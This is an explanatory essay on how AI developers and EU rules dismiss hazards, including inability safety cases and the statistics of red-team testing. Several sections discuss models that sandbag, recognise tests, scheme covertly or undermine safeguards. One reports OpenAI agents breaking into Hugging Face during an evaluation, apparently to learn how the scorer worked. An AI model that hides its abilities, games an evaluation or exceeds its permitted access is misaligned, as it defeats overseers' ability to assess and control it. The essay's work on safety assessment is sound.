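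There is a good argument for leaving slow harms out of a safety framework. These frameworks work mainly by testing a model before release and allowing the developer to delay the release if the result is bad. Such testing is most valuable when the developer could not correct the harm after release. With a slow harm, the developer can release the model, watch what happens and correct it.

Nuclear engineers reason in the same way about slow hazards, but they also have to show that someone is monitoring the hazard and will be able to act. A developer would find that hard to show for a slow social harm, because it sees only what its own models do, and other companies' models may contribute to the same harm. By the time the effect is clear, customers may also depend on the product that causes it, which would make the correction more expensive.

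A developer can reasonably send a hazard to another process if that process covers it. Meta's framework does not specify which process handles each gradual harm or what result would make the company act, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has moved these hazards or dropped them.

### A middle category

OpenAI has a formal place for some of the risks that fail its tests. OpenAI calls them Research Categories: capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet qualify for full tracking. There are five:

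- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in a test than under real conditions;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these areas, working on ways to measure them and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It also says it will periodically review the evidence, after which its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can recommend changes to the framework. Meta has a similar group of outcomes that it thinks deserve investigation now but that it cannot yet measure rigorously.

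Putting a hazard in a Research Category is better than dropping it, because the hazard stays on a published list and is supposed to be revisited. It is weaker than the NRC's partial screening, which still produces a rough estimate for the lesser events. A Research Category has no capability threshold of its own that would trigger safeguards when a model crosses it. For some of these categories, though, OpenAI plans a response when the model is already highly capable in a tracked area, such as requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment.

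OpenAI used to track the nuclear and radiological category fully, and it gives two reasons for demoting it. The first is that a would-be bomb maker faces large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, which is a reason to think the risk is small. The second is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but this has no bearing on the size of the risk. OpenAI also writes that nuclear risks are likely to be of "substantially greater severity", apparently than radiological ones, and that it will prioritise research on them.

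None of the grounds for dismissing a hazard in nuclear safety corresponds to the "measurable" test, because that test describes the assessor's tools and not the hazard. Reactor assessors who cannot quantify a hazard still need a qualitative reason to dismiss it. The test does have a use, since developers cannot base a release decision on a threshold that nobody can measure. It would make more sense to use it to decide which hazards get a threshold than to decide which hazards to leave out.

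### What developers say about the risks they exclude

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is that a developer should justify and document its exclusion of a risk. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks (which includes the criterion on exclusions), analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

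Two researchers each scored part of the criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores. A score of 0 per cent means the framework does not address the criterion, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Developer | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
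| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 16% |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on the criterion about exclusions. Nine of the twelve developers monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those and left out others. OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing inclusion tests, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains why the categories it excludes fail its tests. OpenAI comes close to an explanation when it discusses nuclear weapons, but it never states which of its five tests the category fails.

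Cohere is one of the few developers to reject particular risks openly. It leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, arguing that studies of how likely they are to cause real harm use immature methods and often lack clear threat models. Cohere still scored no more than 10 per cent on the criterion. The low score is defensible because Cohere's reason amounts to saying that researchers know little about these risks, which is a poor basis for treating them as small.

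The developers did even worse on their processes for identifying areas of risk that nobody has listed, with every one scoring between 0 and 10 per cent.

The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They assessed only the published frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. They scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study also covers earlier versions of some documents, including Meta's framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

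Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, but the median developer also falls well short of what its peers have adopted. A framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve has adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 47 per cent on risk identification, about three times the median in both cases. The low scores mean that outsiders usually have no stated reasons to check, but they don't show whether a particular exclusion was wrong, because a developer can leave out the right risks without explaining why.

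### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion is one of the few with a public record. The company's original framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025 and did not make it a Research Category.

OpenAI says it leaves out persuasion because the risks do not fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It says it will handle persuasion by other means, including rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

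Only the first reason is a ground for screening the hazard out. OpenAI cannot solve a problem alone if it needs society-wide solutions, but the problem may still be large. OpenAI asserts the first reason without arguing for it. In its framework, OpenAI gives no scenario to show why even the worst credible case of mass persuasion, such as large-scale incitement to violence, would not cause thousands of deaths. It also doesn't say there whether persuasion fails any of the other tests.

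OpenAI has fair arguments on its side. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, and Fortune cites research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold for persuasive ability would cover such helpful uses along with propaganda, whereas a threshold for the ability to build biological weapons would cover fewer harmless uses. The harm from propaganda also depends on who runs the campaign and how many people it reaches, which a test of the model before release cannot show.

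Later evidence bears on part of the decision. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results make it harder for OpenAI to defend the exclusion by arguing that models lack the ability or that researchers cannot measure it. The donations are especially informative because people gave up money rather than just reporting an opinion. If a model persuades better than skilled humans, a campaign can also buy more persuasion for its money than before, which supports counting the risk as net new.

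But OpenAI did not rely on either defence. It dropped persuasion because of the size and kind of harm. An experiment on debates and donations cannot show that persuasion would kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it does not show whether the effects would be sudden or irreversible. The preprint therefore does not prove the decision wrong, but it makes the missing argument more important, because the ability clearly exists and the decision now depends entirely on the claim about severity.

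Another weakness of the decision is that a stronger model will not by itself reopen the question, as one could if OpenAI had dropped persuasion because its models were too weak. OpenAI dropped persuasion because the harm did not fit a definition, so someone has to show how persuasion could lead to a disaster of the required size. OpenAI's framework does not assign anyone that task.

Developers differ in which hazards they cover. Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve in Stelling and colleagues' study to cover harmful manipulation along with cyberattack, weapons and the automation of AI research.

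Because of European rules, OpenAI has since put the hazard back on one of its lists. When Fortune wrote about the change in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament worried that the draft EU code would make testing for disinformation voluntary. The final Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, includes harmful manipulation and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for instance through election interference.

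OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three risks and divides each into tiers of capability, but it has no tiers for the fourth, harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after deployment may work better than evaluations beforehand. That may well be true for finding influence operations, but monitoring can only find a campaign that is already running. Without a tier or threshold, OpenAI also has not committed in advance to what level of risk would be too high.

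### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. A provider that signs its safety and security chapter must identify its model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable.

Signatories to the Code cannot drop four risks at the identification stage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A provider that thinks its model could never help anyone build a nuclear weapon still has to analyse that risk before finding it acceptable. Providers can therefore still dismiss these four hazards, but only at a stage when they should have evidence.

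For every other risk, the provider has more discretion. It draws up a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decides which of them are systemic. The Code derives three "essential characteristics" from the definition in the Act:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society.
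- Its effects can spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that build on the model.

The Code treats speed and irreversibility differently from Meta and OpenAI. Both can contribute to a systemic risk, but a risk can be systemic without either, so a provider cannot rule out the erosion of public trust merely because it is slow. The Code's first characteristic of systemic risk resembles "net new". If older or smaller models pose the same risk, a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to the most capable ones.

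The value of the open-ended part will depend on how seriously providers take it. OpenAI describes a broad process for identifying systemic risks, with input from academics, industry bodies and governments, and arrives at the same four risks that the Code already requires. That may be the right answer, but it would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published the candidates it rejected and why.

The Code also reduces the work for models that resemble one the provider has already assessed. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it can compare the model with a reference model whose risk it has already found acceptable and whose design and behaviour it knows well. There must be no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks.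 The provider must also know of no change in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the provider does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. OpenAI also lists the rule among its reasons for not updating its safety report on a model at the usual six-monthly review.

This reasoning is close to the nuclear ground that the design already covers something worse, and the Code's condition about scenarios serves a similar purpose to the IAEA's "same way" requirement. It stops a provider from comparing only benchmark scores when, for example, the new model can act on a user's computer and the old one could only write text. The comparison still depends on the benchmarks detecting any relevant difference and on the first assessment having been right. If the provider wrongly accepted a hazard in the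 reference model, it repeats the mistake for every model it compares with that one. A model can later lose the status, so the provider has to keep checking whether the comparison holds.

### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. Providers of systems for these uses have extensive duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. A provider that does this dismisses all of the system's hazards at once, so a mistake has wider effects than wrongly dismissing one hazard.

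The general condition is that the system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The Act specifies four situations in which this may apply, and one is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
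- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has marked inconsistently is an example.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

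Preparatory work is the hardest of these four grounds to judge. A search tool that makes some documents in an applicant's file easier to find than others may largely determine what the official reads, so it could materially influence the decision even though the official makes it.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if one of the four situations applies. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A tool that only removes duplicate job applications could qualify for the exemption, but one that also estimates how long each applicant would stay in the job could not. As with the Code's four specified risks, the provider has no discretion here.

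A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities if they ask. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it must also register itself and the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing registration but keeping the documentation duty, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council and the Parliament opposed the change, and the compromise that became law in 2026 appears to keep registration. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the package also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will apply to the first group from December 2027.

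Registration involves little paperwork, but it matters because an authority has to know that a system exists before it can ask for the documentation showing why the provider dismissed the risk. A public register also lets researchers and affected people notice that a company has exempted, say, a recruitment tool. The Commission argued that registration burdens providers of systems that pose little risk. That is true when an exemption is correct, but nobody can tell in advance which exemptions are correct, and registration helps people find the ones that aren't.

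A regulator that disagrees with a provider's classification of an AI system can require the provider to treat the system as high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. But the provider makes the first decision alone, and the system may have been in use for years before a regulator reviews the classification.

### Assessing the whole system instead of a short list

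In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) object that current assessments test selected risks and often leave the assumptions behind the selection undocumented. Their "PRA for AI" framework draws on nuclear and aerospace practice and starts from the AI system instead of a list of feared outcomes.

Assessors first go through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", meaning what it can do, what it knows about particular fields, and what its tools and access permit. For each aspect, they ask what harm it could lead to. They then trace pathways forwards from the aspect to its effects on society and backwards from a harm to the aspects that could produce it. For each pathway, they estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, breaking complicated scenarios into smaller steps and using common reference scales. They record their evidence and assumptions,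 and a software tool combines the estimates into a report card for the whole system.

This would address several weaknesses of the inclusion tests. A slow harm would get an estimate like any other, so its timing alone would not exclude it. Persuasion would be assessed because the model can do it, whether or not anyone had already connected it with thousands of deaths. If assessors then judged the risk to be small, critics could challenge their estimate and the reasoning behind it.

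The method's weak point is that its numerical estimates have little data behind them. Even the nuclear estimate for extreme solar flares drew on some 400 years of observations, while the most capable AI models are replaced within months and have caused none of the catastrophes in question, so assessors have to rely largely on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make that judgement more rigorous with scales and records, but two careful teams could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no accident record to show which was closer. A combined score on a report card may therefore look more precise than the estimates used to produce it.

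The taxonomy does not remove the need for screening either. Pairing 30 aspects with 20 kinds of harm would give assessors 600 combinations, not counting those that involve two aspects at once. No team could study all of them in depth, so it would have to set most aside after a quick look. Even that would be more than most developers document now, but the team would need defensible grounds for stopping there. For a single model, the most convenient ground is usually that it cannot yet do the thing in question.

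## Dismissing a hazard because the model lacks the capability

A developer that makes an inability argument claims that its model could not cause a particular harm even with every safeguard switched off. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish this from the claim that existing safeguards would stop the model ("control") and the claim that the model could cause the harm but would behave well ("trustworthiness"). They consider inability the simplest and best understood of the three. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, wrote that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

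A sound argument that a model lacks the capability to cause a harm is a very strong ground for dismissing that hazard. It doesn't depend on filters working or users being honest, and it would still hold if the developer let anyone download the model. The closest equivalent in nuclear safety is dismissing a hazard, such as hail, because it cannot damage anything the plant needs. The AI argument is more likely to become outdated, because developers spend much of their effort on making models more capable, while nobody is working to make hail more damaging.

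Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual form of the argument. A red team (people who play the part of an attacker) lists ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which any model capable of those strategies should be able to do, and shows that the model fails them even after training on them. The argument needs five premises:

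1. The harm requires a certain capability.
2. The test measures that capability.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker would.
4. The model did not deliberately underperform.
5. The result holds for later tools and versions.

If the five premises are independent and a developer is 90 per cent sure of each, it should be only about 59 per cent sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). The model may be harmless even if one of them is false, but the developer would then need another reason to think so.

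### The harm requires the capability

Google DeepMind relied on this premise in 2025, when it published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, so the hazard could be dismissed if the model lacked either.

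Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They cite two cases in which a single change did great damage without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers argue that access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks made the damage possible in both cases. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so their point depends mainly on CrowdStrike.

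DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, and that staff would catch a model after its first deliberate attempt to do such damage. This reply is reasonable for harms that take many steps, but it fails if the first attempt causes severe harm. The premise would also still need more evidence. DeepMind labelled its support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only an analogy with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has mostly prevented from sabotaging their employers.

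Goemans and colleagues are more cautious in their template for cyberattacks. They ask developers to list risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target, and to start with those that require the least skill. In one example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the AI model cannot help in these easier scenarios, they argue, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This reasoning holds if tasks that are easier for people are also easier for AI models, which is not always the case.

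The template also covers only familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the argument. Feakins and colleagues object that the template doesn't show how this evidence supports the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. This gap matters because monitoring may not reveal a new kind of attack until someone has tried it.

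### The test measures the capability

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxies such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They therefore test quite a narrow claim, which in the cyber template may be that the model scored no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice", one level above the non-expert, on a set of exercises in finding vulnerabilities.

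For an inability argument, a proxy task must be no harder than the real task, since a dangerous model might otherwise fail it. A proxy can also be hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring software that the model handles badly. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers justify each proxy with expert opinion or baseline experiments. If professionals who can carry out the real attack fail the proxy, it is too hard. But such an experiment shows only what is hard for people, so it doesn't fully rule out that a model could fail the proxy and still manage the attack in some other way.

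### The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would

A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out its full ability. Poor elicitation can make a model look safe when it is only badly equipped. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate mobile phones, gives an example. When the experimenters took away the agents' screenshots, unsafe outcomes fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent of cases, while the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent. Among the remaining cases, about 20 per cent were unsafe before the change and about 18 per cent after it, so the agents that still acted were hardly any safer.

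The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice makes the third premise a requirement. Signatories must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as relevant attackers could, and must test the model with the kinds of tools it will have when in use. They must also give testers enough computing power and staff, including staff to look for software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

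One objection is that attackers have much longer than 20 days, can share discoveries, and can use techniques that nobody knew at the time of the test. A developer can answer that it has advantages too, such as a version of the model without safety training, the ability to train the model on the task, and large amounts of computing power. An individual who can reach the model only through a website has none of these. The premise is therefore easiest to defend when the attackers are amateurs using a hosted model, and hardest when the attacker is a state that has obtained a copy.

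Developers rarely make this comparison in public. One framework that Stelling and colleagues graded lists prompting, further training and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. The framework scored 50 per cent on the relevant criterion because the developer gives no empirical evidence that these methods match what attackers would do.

### The model did not deliberately underperform

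To underperform only in tests (sandbagging), a model has to recognise tests, and current models often can. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that, given one record of a test and one of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent.

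Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that auditors could not reliably distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had made to underperform, though further training brought out the hidden ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows models reasoning about the test itself, although apparently to get a better score rather than to underperform.

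None of this shows that a released model has passed a dangerous-capability test by hiding what it could do. A developer can also reply that a weak model is unlikely to deceive testers consistently, and that training it on the task should expose most attempts. The argument that the model is too weak to deceive becomes circular for stronger models, because testers who want to show that a model lacks situational awareness need it to answer honestly, and a model with enough situational awareness might not.

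### The result holds for later tools and versions

Clymer and colleagues require that the model stay incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. After release, a developer can make the model more capable by connecting it to new tools, giving it a longer memory or letting it work longer on each problem.

If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind also assumes that the models it builds before the next scheduled test will not reach the critical level. The gap between the two levels leaves room for later gains, so the assumption is safe only if capabilities grow by less than that gap between tests. The outside reviewers object that DeepMind is working on some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument, because situational awareness and parts of stealth also make a product more useful. They want the company to state what observed behaviour would show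 that the argument no longer holds.

An expiry date would partly meet this objection. The developer can tie the result to one version with one set of tools, for a few months, and repeat the test if anything changes. Under the EU Code, a provider must already describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. But an expiry date helps little with a model that people can download. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot withdraw such a model once copies are circulating, so the original argument has to account for tools that do not yet exist.

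### Eleven weaknesses in one argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. In August 2026 they published 18 reasons why RobotCorp's safety argument might fail, 11 of which concern inability. One of the researchers had led the outside review of DeepMind's argument, so these reasons do not independently confirm that review. The table groups the 11 by the premise they put in doubt.

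| Premise in doubt | Weakness | Severity, as rated by Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the capability | Harm can emerge unplanned or from failures that involve no stealth | Moderate |
| | The model may use strategies that no human would, so comparing it with humans may understate the risk | Structural |
| | It may get past oversight by non-human abilities, and it has more opportunities than an employee | Moderate |
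| | It could try every configuration by brute force without understanding its situation | Moderate |
| The test measures the capability | "Basic situational awareness" has no precise definition, so testers could choose tasks that favour the conclusion they want | Moderate |
| | The stealth tests are deliberately less realistic and do not separate stealth from other abilities | Moderate |
| | The human scores are noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison with the model reverses | Moderate |
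| | The claims about stealth and awareness both rest on the same kind of proxy test | High |
| The model did not underperform | The awareness tests are narrow, may measure something else, and include no measures against sandbagging | Moderate |
| | A model aware of its situation could recognise the test and adjust its behaviour | High |
| The result holds for later tools | Tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked | High |

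None of the 11 weaknesses is about how hard a human attacker would try, because the adversary in a scheming scenario is the model. An inability argument about weapons or cyberattacks would have that additional weakness.

Barrett and colleagues write that many of these weaknesses would defeat an argument that relied on inability alone. They matter less for RobotCorp because it also plans to monitor the agent's code and build robots that tolerate harmful software. The team intends to delete the inability part. Its severity ratings come from a twelve-week exercise about an imaginary company, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements.

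They also dispute whether DeepMind's argument is about inability. DeepMind assumes that the model works under Google's internal oversight, so part of the safety comes from that oversight, which a customer such as RobotCorp doesn't get with the model. They think genuine inability arguments would be very useful to customers but will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems, and they give as an example the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident.

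### What a clean result shows

Even if all five premises are true, a test has a limited number of trials. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts of some kind, and each prompt is an independent trial. The chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since a worse model would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty:

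(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. The rule gives 3/520, or 0.58 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 0.57 per cent. A developer whose model passes all 520 can say that its harm rate on such prompts is probably below that level, but not that it is zero. A model exactly at the bound would still give about 57 harmful answers to every 10,000 such prompts.

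The upper bound is too low if the prompts resemble each other. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is how strongly their results are correlated. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2 per cent.

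The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is weak evidence about attackers, whose prompts may well look more like the benchmark prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

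Missing tests can also look like clean results. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) checked a simulated system for faults in 72 combinations of component and operating condition. In 17 of them, the system had produced too little data for any comparison, and one more dropped out later. They recorded these as "not evaluated" instead of "no fault found". In a separate check, their method raised no false alarms on 20 healthy components, which still leaves an upper bound of about 14 per cent on its false-alarm rate. AI developers seldom publish the counts needed to calculate such a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials.

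### How rare a harm can a test exclude?

Kaur turns the same reasoning into a limit on what testing can achieve. She compares two possibilities: the model has a dangerous harm rate *p*, or it has an acceptable rate of half that. A clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*/2)

A tester therefore needs about (2 ln *k*)/*p* prompts to cut those odds by a factor of *k*. Kaur's figures show this number rising in proportion to the harm's rarity.

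| What the clean run should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is dangerous | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Pass a dangerous model less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts but far too few to detect one that occurs once in ten thousand. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds that the hazard is present once the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

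The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, and its harm rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often current models would give real help with weapons. Kaur traces the core of the mathematics to a 1983 paper on clinical studies. Her choice of comparison also raises the number of prompts required. Testers would need only about half as many if they compared the dangerous model with one that never does harm. The rarest harms would still require tens of thousands of prompts, so the general conclusion holds.

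The limit assumes that trials are approximately independent, but skilled attackers adapt each attempt to the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign of such attempts as one trial. If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to do the same.

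If an attack campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, one failure cuts the odds that a model is unacceptable by only a third. To know how much evidence a failed attack provides, testers first have to try the same attack on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

### From a negative test to a probability

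Bayes' rule combines the quality of a test with what the developer believed beforehand. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is capable of some harm. Its test detects 80 per cent of capable models (the sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of incapable ones (the specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be capable and the test would miss 20 of them. It would clear 855 of the 900 incapable ones. The chance that a model is capable despite a negative test is then

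20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

Poor elicitation or sandbagging reduces the test's sensitivity. If the test detects only 40 per cent of capable models, it misses 60 instead of 20, and the chance that a model with a negative result is capable becomes 60/(60 + 855), or about 6.6 per cent. The developer sees the same negative result in both cases, but in the second it lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent.

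Whether 2.3 per cent is low enough depends on the size of the possible loss. A loss ten thousand times the cost of the analysis, as in the earlier example, calls for more than 99.99 per cent confidence. Starting from the same 10 per cent, a single test would need to detect over 99.9 per cent of capable models to reach that confidence. No published dangerous-capability test has been shown to be that sensitive, and showing it would require trying the test on more than a thousand capable models. At this level of required confidence, a negative test can justify a dismissal only if the hazard was already very unlikely or other evidence supports the dismissal.

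### The biology trial

Developers can avoid proxies by measuring whether a model helps people do a dangerous task, or one close to it. Hong and colleagues did this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

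About 5.2 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group (roughly five). The difference is not statistically significant. With so few successes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are compatible with anything from AI greatly reducing novices' success rate to AI nearly tripling it.

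Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues' combined estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they did the analysis afterwards.

The trial is evidence against the strongest fears about models of that generation, since a fivefold or tenfold increase in success would be hard to reconcile with these figures. But it can't support dismissing the hazard. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate. The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain or what newer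 models can do.

### Treating a hazard as present until someone rules it out

When a developer can prove neither that a model has a capability nor that it lacks it, the developer has to choose which to assume. Developers usually treat a model as safe until a test shows that it has crossed a threshold. Under a stricter standard, which nuclear screening also uses by default, the developer applies the safeguards unless it can rule the capability out.

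Several rules partly reflect the stricter standard. A developer in Stelling and colleagues' study promises in-depth tests if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The EU Code says that providers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule the risk out. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. But the Code does not define how much evidence is conclusive, so providers still have considerable freedom to decide when they have ruled out a risk.

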